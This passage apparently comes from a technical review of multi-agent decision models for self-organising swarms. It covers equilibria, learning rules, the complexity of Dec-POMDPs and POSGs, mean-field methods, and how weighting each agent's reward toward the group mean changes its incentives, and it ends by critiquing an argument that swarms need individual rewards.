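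Agents that play a game repeatedly can more easily reach a weaker kind of equilibrium, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*. It resembles a correlated equilibrium, except that each agent must decide whether to follow its recommendation before hearing it. An agent's *regret* is how much higher its payoff would have been if it had always played the single action that is best in hindsight. Many simple learning rules drive the average regret to zero. If all agents use such rules, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

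This is a much weaker form of stability. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors always make the same move as each other, and use each move a third of the time. Neither would gain by switching permanently to rock, paper or scissors, so neither has regret. But a player told to play rock could infer that the opponent will play rock too, and would do better with paper. The pattern is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium. The concept can still give useful predictions about welfare. In the road example, the bound of 4/3 also holds for the average travel time of drivers who learn without regret.

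Shared rewards make learning easier because they give the game a *potential function*, a single quantity that changes by the same amount as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its behaviour. The shared reward is itself such a function, and some games with individual rewards have one too. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* gives an algorithm with which agents in games with a potential function can learn approximate equilibria independently. It requires that agents affect each other only through rewards, not through states or observations. This requirement rules out the broadcast channel, where one node's transmission can leave the other's message stuck in its buffer, and stigmergy, which depends on changing what others observe.

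Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on the learning rule as well as the rewards. In *log-linear learning*, one agent at a time reconsiders its choice and picks each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is its payoff from that option given what the others are doing. A higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, the two foragers would spend about 98% of their time together at A in the long run. Reaching that long-run average may take a very long time, however, because a forager at B with its partner would try A only about once in 400 decisions, or about once in 160,000 with $\beta = 2$.

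The same rule can favour the worse equilibrium when rewards are individual. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who hunts hare always gets 3, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 1. Garrido-Merchán calculates that with $\beta = 2$ both hunters hunt hare 85% of the time and both hunt the stag 12% of the time. If each hunter instead received the sum of the two payoffs, the reward would be 8 when both hunt the stag, 6 when both hunt hare and 4 when they choose differently. Under the same rule, they would then hunt the stag together about 98% of the time.

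Some learning rules can miss the optimum even when agents share a reward. Suppose that site B consists of two patches, and that the foragers still receive 6 if they are both at B, whether or not they choose the same patch. A forager whose partner is still choosing at random among the three places earns an average of 10/3, or about 3.3, at A, but 4 at either patch. If it learns from these averages, it will choose B. Researchers call this error *relative overgeneralisation*. It occurs because an agent judges an action by how well it does against everything its partner tries, including the partner's mistakes.

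Experiments with trained swarms also show that the reward affects which behaviour emerges. *s$^3$* (2026) describes agents that each hold a number and need the others' numbers to answer a question correctly. With a shared reward, about half of the swarms early in training included an agent that never sent its number. By the end of training, about 80% had settled on an efficient convention in which each agent broadcasts once. When each agent was rewarded only for its own answer, the agents stopped sharing. Sending a number helps only the others, so an agent loses nothing by withholding it, even though all would answer better if everyone sent theirs. Swarms with individual rewards still did well at exploring separately, a task in which the agents' interests did not conflict in this way.

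### Several equilibria and no single prediction

When a POSG has several equilibria, it predicts a set of possible outcomes. For the one-step channel with individual rewards, the model implies that at least one node is certain to send, but does not determine whether a message gets through. A network in permanent collision and one that works perfectly are both consistent with it. To predict more, a researcher has to add an account of how the agents reach one equilibrium rather than another, such as a learning rule, a starting point or an established convention.

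A Dec-POMDP determines how well optimal agents will do, but it may not determine what each of them does. On the channel with the shared reward, the conventions "node 1 sends" and "node 2 sends" are equally good. If node 1 was trained in a group that settled on the first and node 2 in a group that settled on the second, both will send and their messages will collide. Garrido-Merchán therefore recommends testing cooperative agents by pairing members of separately trained groups. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* suggests that agents agree beforehand on an order of preference among equally good equilibria. This is easy when one planner computes all the policies, but the members of a self-organising system would have to reach the agreement through their own local interactions or start with it built in.

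## How hard each model is to solve

Comparing every deterministic policy quickly becomes impossible, even in a small game. Each node on the broadcast channel has two actions and two possible observations, which gives it 8 policies for two steps, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. Exact methods therefore try to rule out most policies early. Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein designed a dynamic programming algorithm for POSGs that also works for Dec-POMDPs, but it guarantees an optimal result only if the agents share a reward.

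### Building policies backwards

The algorithm starts with the last step of the game and works backwards. It represents each policy as a *policy tree*, whose root is the agent's first action. Each branch stands for an observation and leads to a smaller tree for the remaining steps. For example, a node following a two-step tree might send first, then wait if there was a collision and send again otherwise.

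A single agent in a POMDP can discard a tree if, for every belief about the state, some other tree does at least as well. With several agents, the value of a tree also depends on what the others plan to do. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues therefore define an agent's belief as a probability distribution over combinations of a state and the other agents' trees. Each round of the algorithm then has three steps:

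1. *Exhaustive backup.* For each agent, the algorithm builds every tree that starts with one of the agent's actions and continues, after each observation, with a tree kept from the previous round. An agent with $|A_i|$ actions, $|O_i|$ observations and $|Q_i|$ kept trees gets $|A_i|\,|Q_i|^{|O_i|}$ new ones.
2. *Evaluation.* The algorithm computes what each new tree is worth to its agent in every state and against every combination of the others' trees. If $q$ is a list of trees, one per agent, $\vec{a}$ is the joint action at their roots and $q_{\vec{o}}$ is the list of smaller trees that follow joint observation $\vec{o}$, then

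$$V_i(s, q) = R_i(s, \vec{a}) + \sum_{s', \vec{o}} P(s', \vec{o} \mid s, \vec{a})\, V_i(s', q_{\vec{o}}).$$

3. *Pruning.* The algorithm removes a tree if some random mixture of the same agent's other trees does at least as well in every state and against every combination of the others' trees. Game theorists call such a tree *very weakly dominated*. A linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, finds the mixture if there is one.

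Removing one agent's tree gives the other agents fewer possibilities to allow for, so some of their trees may become removable too. The algorithm therefore keeps cycling through the agents until it can prune nothing more. The order of the agents can affect which trees remain. Pruning a small tree also saves work later, because the algorithm never builds the larger trees that would have contained it.

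Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues tested the algorithm on the channel with a shared reward and compared it with a brute-force version that never prunes. On a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory, the brute-force version completed three rounds before running out of memory. Without pruning, a fourth round produces 32,768 trees per node, and listing the value of every pair in each of the five states takes 5.4 billion numbers. The pruning version completed the fourth round with about 1% as many trees, and its best pair delivers the optimal 3.89 messages in four steps. The number of trees still grew quickly with the horizon.

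### What pruning can lose

Under a shared reward, pruning always leaves at least one optimal joint policy. Suppose an optimal joint policy includes a tree that the algorithm prunes. Some mixture of the same agent's other trees does at least as well with the same partners. The mixture's value is an average of its trees' values, so at least one of those trees does at least as well too. The agent can switch to that tree without lowering the shared reward, so the new joint policy is also optimal.

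With individual rewards, the same switch leaves the agent no worse off but may harm the others. On the channel, sending weakly dominates waiting at the last step under these rewards, so the first round of pruning removes waiting as an option for both nodes, which eliminates both good one-step equilibria. With the shared reward, waiting survives because it is the better action when the other node has a message and sends it.

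The loss carries over to longer games. When there are two steps, each node has only two trees left, which are to send twice or to wait and then send. The table shows the expected number of messages that each node delivers from full buffers, with node 1's first:

| | Node 2 sends twice | Node 2 waits, then sends |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 sends twice | 0, 0 | 1, 0.1 |
| Node 1 waits, then sends | 0.9, 1 | 0, 0 |

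The better of the two deterministic equilibria in this table delivers 1.9 messages. The full game has an equilibrium that delivers 2, in which node 2 sends and then waits while node 1 waits and then sends. The algorithm cannot find this equilibrium because node 2's tree ends with waiting. However, any equilibrium among the remaining trees is also an equilibrium of the full game, because each agent always has a remaining tree at least as good for it as any discarded one.

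Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues left open whether a more cautious pruning rule could avoid such losses. Even a rule that prunes a tree only if its replacement is strictly better can lose a good policy, because the policy may contain a strictly worse branch that the agent never reaches, and pruning that branch removes the whole policy. Game theorists call such a branch an incredible threat, because it commits the agent to harming itself in a situation the threat is meant to prevent.

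### Worst-case complexity

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. It usually deals with yes-or-no questions, such as whether any joint policy of a Dec-POMDP has an expected total reward of at least $K$. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. NEXP is defined like NP, but it allows exponential time for the check and exponentially long solutions. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

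Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-complete if the horizon is finite and shorter than the number of states. Because P and NEXP are known to differ, no algorithm can solve all of these problems in polynomial time. The result also covers Dec-MDPs, in which the agents could work out the state by pooling their observations.

The proof that the problem is so hard uses a tiling puzzle, in which tiles must cover a square board so that neighbouring tiles match. The board's side length is written in binary, so ten digits can describe a board with more than a million cells. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues turn the puzzle into a game for two agents. Each agent learns the position of one random cell and names a tile for it, and both lose reward if their answers conflict. Neither agent knows the other's cell, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty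 only if they have agreed on a correct tiling of the whole board. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, points out that an agent who knew both cells could make up two matching tiles. The proof therefore depends on the agents having different information, even though they have the same goal.

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) reports that the hardness result extends to approximate solutions. For an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

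Unequal rewards alone do not put the problem in a harder class. In *Competition adds complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007) ask whether a POSG in which each agent may have its own reward has a joint policy that gives every agent a positive expected total. This problem, which they call the cooperative agents problem, is also NEXP-complete. By Allen's account of the method, a computer that checks a proposed joint policy has to compare several expected totals with zero instead of one, which adds little work. The problem also stays in NEXP if the computer must check that a deterministic joint policy is an equilibrium, because once the other agents' policies are fixed, finding one agent's best response is a single-agent problem that takes at most exponential time.

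The added complexity in Goldsmith and Mundhenk's result comes from opponents. In their competing agents problem, two teams of equal size play a POSG, and the task is to decide whether the first team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected total reward whatever the other team does. For teams of two or more, this is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle, an imaginary device that solves any problem in NP in a single step. The problem can be solved by guessing the first team's policies and then using the oracle to check whether the opponents have a reply that defeats them. The oracle makes a difference only if P and NP are different, as most complexity theorists believe.

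Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open the case of one agent against another. Allen found their criterion one-sided because it counts replies in which the opponents harm themselves to hurt the first team. In Allen's "self-preserving" version, the first team must be able to achieve positive totals, and must do so against every reply that also gives the opponents positive totals. This problem is complete for the same class, and the result holds for teams of any size, including single agents.

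| Problem | Rewards | Complete for |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | One agent | P |
| POMDP | One agent | PSPACE (polynomial memory) |
| Dec-POMDP: can the agents earn at least $K$? | Shared | NEXP |
| POSG: can every agent have a positive total? | May differ | NEXP |
| POSG: can a team of two or more succeed against every policy of an equal-sized team? | May differ | NEXP with an NP oracle |

All the multi-agent results in the table assume that agents can remember their whole history, but many swarms follow simpler rules. Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that if each agent chooses its action from its latest observation alone, the problem for cooperative agents is only NP-complete, as it is for a single agent. In these results, the complexity falls when agents have limited memory but not when they share a reward.

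### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Unequal rewards make it harder to find an equilibrium, even if every agent sees the state. If the agents share a reward, such a game is an MMDP, which a planner can solve like an ordinary MDP in time polynomial in the size of the joint-action table. In a general-sum stochastic game, computing a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but researchers do not expect to find a polynomial-time method that solves all of them. Garrido-Merchán reports that computing even an approximate equilibrium of this kind is PPAD-hard for two players who take turns.

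*Value-Set Iteration* (2025) notes that replacing Nash equilibria with correlated ones does not make games easier to solve if policies must be stationary. Stationary policies also exclude strategies such as tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move, and agents in general-sum games often need such strategies to reach the best outcomes. The paper instead offers a method for computing optimal correlated equilibria in stochastic games with several players.

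### What recent methods can solve

Worst-case results do not rule out good methods for particular kinds of problems. Many recent planning methods for Dec-POMDPs use an *occupancy state*, a probability distribution over the hidden state and all the agents' histories. A central planner cannot see what the agents observe, but it can calculate how likely each combination of state and histories is under the policies chosen so far. This turns the problem into one with a fully known state, although the number of probabilities needed to describe that state grows exponentially with the horizon. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) proves that the planner can choose for one agent at a time without reducing the optimal value, which makes methods designed for MDPs easier to apply.

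Other recent methods solve a narrower problem or aim for a weaker solution. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) presents a practical solver for large problems in which actions have deterministic effects. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration* searches for a locally optimal joint policy in polynomial time. The hardness result does not rule this out, because a local optimum need not be close to the best possible value.

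Among POSGs with unequal rewards, planning methods have advanced most for *zero-sum* games, in which two agents have exactly opposed rewards. All equilibria of such a game have the same value, so the agents don't have to settle on one. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) converts these games into fully observable stochastic games without changing their values or equilibria. It bounds the *exploitability* of the policies it computes, which is how far a policy falls short of the best guaranteed value when the opponent plays a best response to it. The paper reports policies for games of up to ten steps and measures exploitability for games of up to seven.

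A newer method handles longer games by improving both players' policies only in situations those policies lead to. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) tests it on a version of the broadcast channel in which the second node receives the negative of the first node's reward. When the game lasted 100 steps, the method found policies with an exploitability of 0.03, in a game with a value of about 1.06. CFR+, an established method for games such as poker, took about five times as long and reached only 0.2. The new method did less well on a game adapted from a robot recycling problem, where exploitability at 100 steps was 0.68 and the game's value was about 4.9.

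These results are of limited use for swarms, whose members rarely have exactly opposed interests. For general-sum POSGs, *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (Sang and Maheshwari, 2026) analyses a simpler game in which agents remember only a fixed number of recent steps. It proves that an equilibrium of this simpler game is an approximate equilibrium of the original one, and that the error shrinks as the memory grows. However, finding that equilibrium still requires solving a general-sum game.

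Their proof also assumes that old information gradually stops mattering, and that the agents' policies do not affect what their common information implies about the state and their private information. The broadcast channel violates the second assumption because how likely a buffer is to be full depends on how often its node sends. Stigmergy violates it too, since the marks insects leave in their environment depend on how they behave.

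*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) gives a method for general-sum games in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds, but leaves the partially observable case to future work. The leader-follower model would also be a poor fit for self-organising systems, because they have no leader.

### Very large groups

The number of joint policies normally grows exponentially with the number of agents, but if the agents are interchangeable, a planner only needs to track how many follow each policy. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) gives an example with 12 agents, each with two actions and two observations. Each agent has 8 possible policies for two steps, so there are about 69 billion ways to assign policies to agents but only 50,388 different combinations of counts.

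Karabulut and Braun adapted the dynamic programming algorithm to work with these counts. Its running time is polynomial in the number of agents if the horizon and the numbers of actions, observations and agent types are fixed. The exponents can still be large, and counting helps only in large groups. Karabulut and Braun had earlier applied the same idea to POSGs, so the saving comes from the agents' symmetry and does not require a shared reward.

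Mean-field methods describe a group by its *mean field*, the proportion of agents in each state. They assume that agents are interchangeable and affect one another only through these proportions. As the group grows, random differences between agents average out, and in the limit of infinitely many agents, the mean field follows a predictable course under any given policy.

In *mean-field control*, the agents share an objective. A planner chooses a policy for the whole population, taking into account how that policy changes the mean field. In a *mean-field game*, each agent pursues its own objective. A single agent is too small to change the mean field, so it treats the mean field as given and chooses a best response. The solution is an equilibrium in which these best responses reproduce that mean field.

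In the earlier example of drivers choosing between two roads, the mean-field game ends in the slow equilibrium, with everyone on the second road, while mean-field control splits the drivers equally. Travel time depends on traffic in the same way in both cases, but only the planner in mean-field control takes into account the delay each driver causes the others.

Cui, Hauck and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior* that mean-field games have helped researchers analyse how collective behaviour emerges but have been less useful for engineering it. They wanted to design swarms, so they chose mean-field control. Theories of mean-field games with partial observation already existed, and Cui and colleagues introduced a corresponding form of control in discrete time, in which each agent acts on its own partial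 observations.

A problem with infinitely many agents can approximate a Dec-POMDP whose agents all follow the same memoryless policy. An optimal policy for the infinite group is nearly optimal for a large finite one. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, the error in the mean field (the distribution of agents over states) shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of agents, so a swarm four times as large has about half the error. The proof requires that small changes in the mean field have only small effects. This excludes sharp thresholds, such as a rule that changes how agents move as soon as half of them are in one place.

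The infinite problem can then be treated as an MDP whose state is the mean field. During training, the learning algorithm has access to the mean field and picks one rule at a time for all agents to follow. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations, and the choice of rule must not be random. If the best plan is for all agents to gather in the same place, either A or B, agents that choose independently at random will split into two groups.

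Cui and colleagues trained 200 simulated agents to gather in one place, move in the same direction and synchronise their rhythms. The moving agents scored above 0.9 for alignment on every type of surface tested, where 0 means no alignment and 1 means perfect alignment. The method usually performed about as well as standard multi-agent learning algorithms, so its main advantage is its theoretical guarantees. Those guarantees do not yet cover random events that affect the whole swarm at once. Cui and colleagues also leave physical collisions and interactions between only a few neighbours to future work. Robots that block each other at the entrance to a nest interact in this way.

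## Unequal rewards and conflicting interests

In a POSG, the agents' rewards can differ in any way. One agent's reward may be ten times another's, or the two may be exact opposites. Agents with unequal rewards have conflicting interests only if they rank some joint policies differently, and even then each may do best by acting as a team would want.

### From identical to opposed rewards

The agents' rewards can relate to each other in several ways:

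| Relation between the rewards | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | $R_i = R$ for every agent | Both nodes on the broadcast channel get 1 for any delivered message |
| Positively rescaled | $R_i = a_i R + b_i$, with $a_i > 0$ | Node 1 gets 1 for any delivered message and node 2 gets 10 |
| Different, with the same best joint policy | One joint policy maximises every $V_i$ | The stag hunt |
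| Mixed motives | The agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict, and no joint policy is best for all | The prisoner's dilemma |
| Opposed | $R_1 = -R_2$, for two agents | The broadcast channel with node 2's reward set to the negative of node 1's |

Only identical rewards satisfy the definition of a Dec-POMDP, but rescaled rewards lead to the same behaviour. In a game of $h$ stages, agent $i$'s value is

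$$V_i(\pi) = a_i V(\pi) + b_i h.$$

Since $a_i$ is positive, $V_i$ rises exactly when $V$ does. Every agent therefore ranks the joint policies in the same order and has the same best responses as under $R$, so a planner can replace all the rewards with $R$ and solve a Dec-POMDP. The constant $b_i$ is harmless only if the agents cannot change the number of stages. If a search ends when the last target disappears, a bonus for every step would give a robot a reason to leave one target unfound.

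In the stag hunt, the two hunters' rewards are not rescaled versions of each other, because a hunter who hunts hare alone gets 3 while the other gets 1. But both get their highest reward, 4, when they hunt the stag together. A joint policy that is best for every agent is always a Nash equilibrium and maximises the total reward. As with a shared reward, there may be other equilibria.

Some games with mixed motives are *social dilemmas*, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines as games with a tension between individual and collective rationality. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives exact conditions for games in which each agent either cooperates or defects. Cooperating must always raise the group's total reward, defecting must give the individual a higher reward in at least some situations, and every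 agent must prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. The couple who disagree about opera and football have mixed motives but no social dilemma, because their total reward is highest when they attend either event together.

When two agents' rewards are exactly opposed, they always sum to zero, so there is no swarm benefit to weigh against private benefit.

### A weight on the swarm's benefit

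Sun and colleagues describe self-organising agents as balancing the benefit of the swarm against their own. A single number can express this balance. Let $x_i$ be agent $i$'s own gain and $\bar{x}$ the mean gain of all $n$ agents. Agent $i$'s reward is then

$$u_i = (1 - w)\,x_i + w\,\bar{x}, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1.$$

Each agent weights its own gain by $1 - w + w/n$ and every other agent's gain by $w/n$. At $w = 0$ an agent counts only its own gain, and at $w = 1$ every agent receives the group mean, so the model is a Dec-POMDP.

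Adding up the rewards gives $\sum_i u_i = \sum_i x_i$ for any $w$. The weight only redistributes rewards, so it changes each agent's incentives but not which joint policy is best for the group. The formula also works for games over time, because mixing the rewards at every step gives the same expected total as mixing the totals at the end.

### Two foragers at a doorway

Suppose that two foragers meet at a nest entrance, and each can yield or push. Their own gains are as follows, with the first forager's gain given first:

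| | Second yields | Second pushes |
|---|---|---|
| First yields | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First pushes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

With $w = 0$ this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both push and get 1 instead of 2. The group mean is 2 if both yield, 1.5 if only one pushes and 1 if both push. Putting these figures into the formula gives the mixed rewards:

| | Second yields | Second pushes |
|---|---|---|
| First yields | 2, 2 | $1.5w$, $3 - 1.5w$ |
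| First pushes | $3 - 1.5w$, $1.5w$ | 1, 1 |

If the second forager yields, the first does better to yield too when

$$2 > 3 - 1.5w, \quad \text{that is, when } w > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If the second forager pushes, the first does better to yield when

$$1.5w > 1, \quad \text{which again means } w > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The two conditions coincide because pushing always raises the pusher's payoff by 1 and lowers the other forager's by 2. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, reach the same threshold for a prisoner's dilemma with this structure. They add a multiple of the group's total payoff to each player's payoff and find that the smallest multiple that makes the best outcome an equilibrium is 1, which corresponds to $w = 2/3$.

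At $w = 0.8$, if one forager pushes and the other yields, the pusher gets 1.8 and the other gets 1.2. Because their rewards differ, the game is not a Dec-POMDP, and each forager would rather be the one that pushes. But yielding is the better reply to either action, so the only equilibrium is for both to yield, which is also what a team planner would choose. At $w = 0.5$, the pusher gets 2.25 and the other gets 0.75. Pushing is now the better reply to either action, so both foragers push and get 1 each. At $w = 2/3$, each forager is indifferent between pushing and yielding, so all four outcomes are equilibria.

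Knowing that a swarm's members have unequal rewards is therefore not enough to predict whether self-interest will harm the group. For any $w$ between $2/3$ and 1, these foragers behave just as they would with a shared reward.

The calculation assumes that both foragers' gains are in the same unit. Apt and Schäfer prove that multiplying every gain by the same positive number does not change the threshold. Multiplying only one agent's gains is also harmless if they are its final rewards, but it can change the whole problem if a designer then mixes them with the other agent's. If the second forager's gains count triple, for example, the pair's total is highest when the second pushes and the first yields, at 9 compared with 8 if both yield.

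### Group size

In a larger group, the threshold depends on how many agents benefit when one yields. Suppose that pushing gains an agent $g$ and costs all the others together $l$, where $l$ is greater than $g$. Pushing then changes the agent's mixed reward by

$$(1 - w)\,g - \frac{w\,(l - g)}{n},$$

which is negative when

$$w > \frac{n g}{(n-1)\,g + l}.$$

The table gives this threshold for $g = 1$ in two cases. In one, yielding brings the other agents a total benefit of 2, however many there are. In the other, it brings each of them a benefit of 2.

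| Agents | Total benefit of 2 | Benefit of 2 for each other agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.34 |

If the total benefit is fixed, a larger group needs a weight closer to 1, because the mean spreads the same benefit over more agents. Yielding at a doorway is more like this case, since it helps only the foragers nearby. A larger group needs a smaller weight if every member benefits, as is roughly true of an alarm call that all of them can hear.

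Agents with local effects can also do without a group-wide mean. Willis and colleagues study a ring in which each agent's action affects only one neighbour. With the doorway's gains and ten agents, each agent could keep at most 18% of its own gain if it shared the rest equally with all the others. If it shares only with the neighbour whose behaviour affects it, it can keep two thirds, regardless of the ring's size. When an agent affects everyone but the effect halves with each step of distance, sharing with the two nearest neighbours is enough, and the share each agent can keep never falls below one third.

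The threshold can be misleading when actions are graded. Apt and Schäfer analyse a common resource from which each of $n$ agents takes a fraction $s_i$, for a gain of $s_i(1 - \sum_j s_j)$. The total gain is highest when the agents together take half. If one agent then takes slightly more, it gains in proportion to the extra amount, while the group loses only in proportion to the square of that amount. For any weight below 1, some small increase is therefore worthwhile for the agent, so the exact optimum is not an equilibrium. But the group's loss can be tiny. With two agents and $w = 0.9$, the equilibrium condition gives a combined take of 52%, which yields 99.8% of the best possible total, compared with 89% at $w = 0$.

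### Repeated meetings and partial observation

If the two foragers know how many times they will meet, repetition does not change the threshold. At the last meeting, their actions cannot affect any later rewards, so they act as they would in a single meeting. The same then holds for the meeting before it, and so on back to the first.

If there is always a chance $\gamma$ of another meeting, a forager can yield until the other pushes and then push at every later meeting. When both follow this policy, a forager that pushes gets $3 - 1.5w$ once and 1 from then on, instead of 2 every time. For weights below $2/3$, pushing does not pay if

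$$\gamma \ge \frac{1 - 1.5w}{2 - 1.5w}.$$

Entirely selfish foragers therefore need at least a 50% chance of meeting again, while foragers with $w = 0.5$ need only 20%. Repetition can make up for a low weight, but it does not remove the bad equilibrium, in which both always push. It also works only if the foragers can recognise each other, which may be difficult in a large swarm.

Partial observation weakens this mechanism, because a forager that cannot tell a push from an accident does not know when to retaliate. It can also change the threshold for a single meeting. Suppose that a forager cannot see whether the other is at the entrance, and believes that it is with probability $p$. Yielding to an empty doorway costs the forager 1 and helps nobody, so pushing now costs the other an average of only $2p$. The threshold becomes

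$$w > \frac{2}{1 + 2p},$$

which is $0.67$ when $p = 1$ and $0.8$ when $p = 0.75$. At $p = 0.5$ the threshold reaches 1. If the other is even less likely to be there, pushing is better for the pair as well, and a Dec-POMDP planner would recommend it.

A high weight also does not help agents choose among several good outcomes. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. At $w = 0.6$ all three such outcomes become equilibria, but the players still have to decide which of them will defect.

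### Where the weight comes from

A designer may choose $w$ directly. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play a video game between two teams of five. The system uses the same formula as the doorway example and calls the weight "team spirit". OpenAI wanted the whole team to succeed, which corresponds to a weight of 1, but a lower weight early in training gave each agent clearer feedback on its own play. In a second training run, the weight started at 0.3 and rose to 0.8 after about two weeks. The agents matched the original system's skill before a planned increase to 1. The unequal rewards were a training aid for a team with a common goal. Difference rewards and potential functions can serve the same purpose.

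In animals, kinship can play the part of $w$, because an animal that helps a relative also helps copies of its own genes.

Self-interested agents might also agree on a weight by contract. Willis and colleagues imagine villagers who each promise to share part of the wood they cut, which reduces the incentive to overharvest a common forest. In the doorway example, such a contract would raise each selfish forager's payoff from 1 to 2. The agents need a common currency and a way to make promises binding. Even then, some may refuse, because in a version of chicken, a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway can hope for a payoff of 4 without a contract but only 3 with one.

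Without a binding contract, choosing how much to share can become a social dilemma. *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (Belzner, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a coin is worth 1 to a yellow agent and 2 to a blue one. If both try to take it, each succeeds half the time, so yellow's expected earnings are 0.5 and blue's are 1. If yellow stays away and blue pays it between 0.5 and 1, both do better. Belzner and colleagues also simulated markets with 10, 50 and 100 agents that could share their earnings. Total earnings rose with the proportion of agents that shared, but agents that kept everything earned more than those that shared. An agent free to set its own weight therefore had a reason to set it to zero.

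### Other ways of mixing rewards

Researchers write the balance between own and group reward in several ways. The same doorway produces a different threshold in most of them:

| Agent $i$'s reward | Yielding is the better reply when |
|---|---|
| $(1-w)$ × own gain + $w$ × group mean | $w > 2/3$ |
| Own gain + $\alpha$ × group total | $\alpha > 1$ |
| $(1-\lambda)$ × own gain + $\lambda$ × group total | $\lambda > 1/2$ |
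| $(1-\delta)$ × own gain + $\delta$ × total of the others | $\delta > 1/3$ |
| $s$ × own gain + $(1-s)$ × mean of the others | $s < 2/3$ |

A reported weight of 0.5 may thus mean quite different things, depending on the formula.

The weight can also differ between agents. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that when all agents have the same weight, some may ignore their own task and do the group's work regardless of who else is present. Groups with varied weights learned policies that worked better in new situations. Wong and colleagues cite a finding that learning agents reach cooperation more often even if only one of two cares about the other. The stag hunt suggests why. A selfish hunter should hunt the stag only if the probability that its partner will do so is above $2/3$, but a hunter with $w = 1$ needs only a probability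 above $1/3$. Once that hunter commits to the stag, its selfish partner does best to join in. At the doorway, however, a selfish forager would push past a generous one.

Other methods share rewards among only some of the agents. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022), agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and receive a reward based on their team's results, which gives them a reason to help teammates but no direct reason to help outsiders. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, let agents weigh several such goals at once, and ask whether some individual incentive can benefit the team. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, have each agent adjust how much reward it gives the others during play. The agent estimates how much another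 agent's action helped it, compared with other actions the other agent might have taken, and gives more to those that helped more. Because it sees only part of the world, it predicts the others' actions by simulating what they observe.

For complex games, researchers have to estimate the threshold by training agents at different weights. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* for two partially observable games with seven agents. Their results correspond to a $w$ of about 0.8 for harvesting apples and 0.85 for a game that also requires cleaning a river. A third game, with five agents, was not a dilemma, although it looked like one. Its red mushrooms give 1 to the agent that eats them, while green ones give 2 split among everyone, and eating either kind makes more of the same colour grow. Green mushrooms were the better choice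 even for a selfish agent, because the others eat the green ones that grow as a result and it shares the reward. Agents that trained together from scratch still ate almost only red mushrooms and earned less, because the benefit of eating green ones came too many steps later for them to learn it.

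## The argument that self-organising systems need individual rewards

In a short passage, Sun and colleagues explain why they model self-organising systems as POSGs rather than Dec-POMDPs. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A self-organising system is decentralised, and its members act on local information.
2. Its members have unequal rewards, even when they collaborate.
3. They need to balance the swarm's benefit against their own.
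4. In a Dec-POMDP, all agents have the same collective reward.
5. The POSG therefore fits a self-organising system better and is closer to natural swarms.

The statement about the Dec-POMDP is true by definition. Sun and colleagues cite no evidence for what they say about the members' rewards.

### Local information fits both models

Sun and colleagues classify multi-agent models by the number of agents, whether the state changes, what the agents can observe and whether they share a reward. The POSG and the Dec-POMDP differ only in whether the agents share a reward, and the definition of self-organisation does not mention rewards. A leaderless group of robots that can see only a few metres meets this definition whether or not the robots share a reward. The argument so depends entirely on what the members' rewards are like.

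Agents can have unequal rewards even if the same rule applies to all of them. For example, in the search task that Sun and colleagues designed, a robot scores only if it finds a target itself.

Unequal rewards need not create a conflict. For example, the two foragers at the nest entrance have no conflict when they put a weight of 0.8 on the group's mean gain. Unequal rewards are therefore not enough to show that members must balance their own benefit against the swarm's. Members must do so only if what is best for a member is sometimes worse for the swarm.

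### Rules and rewards

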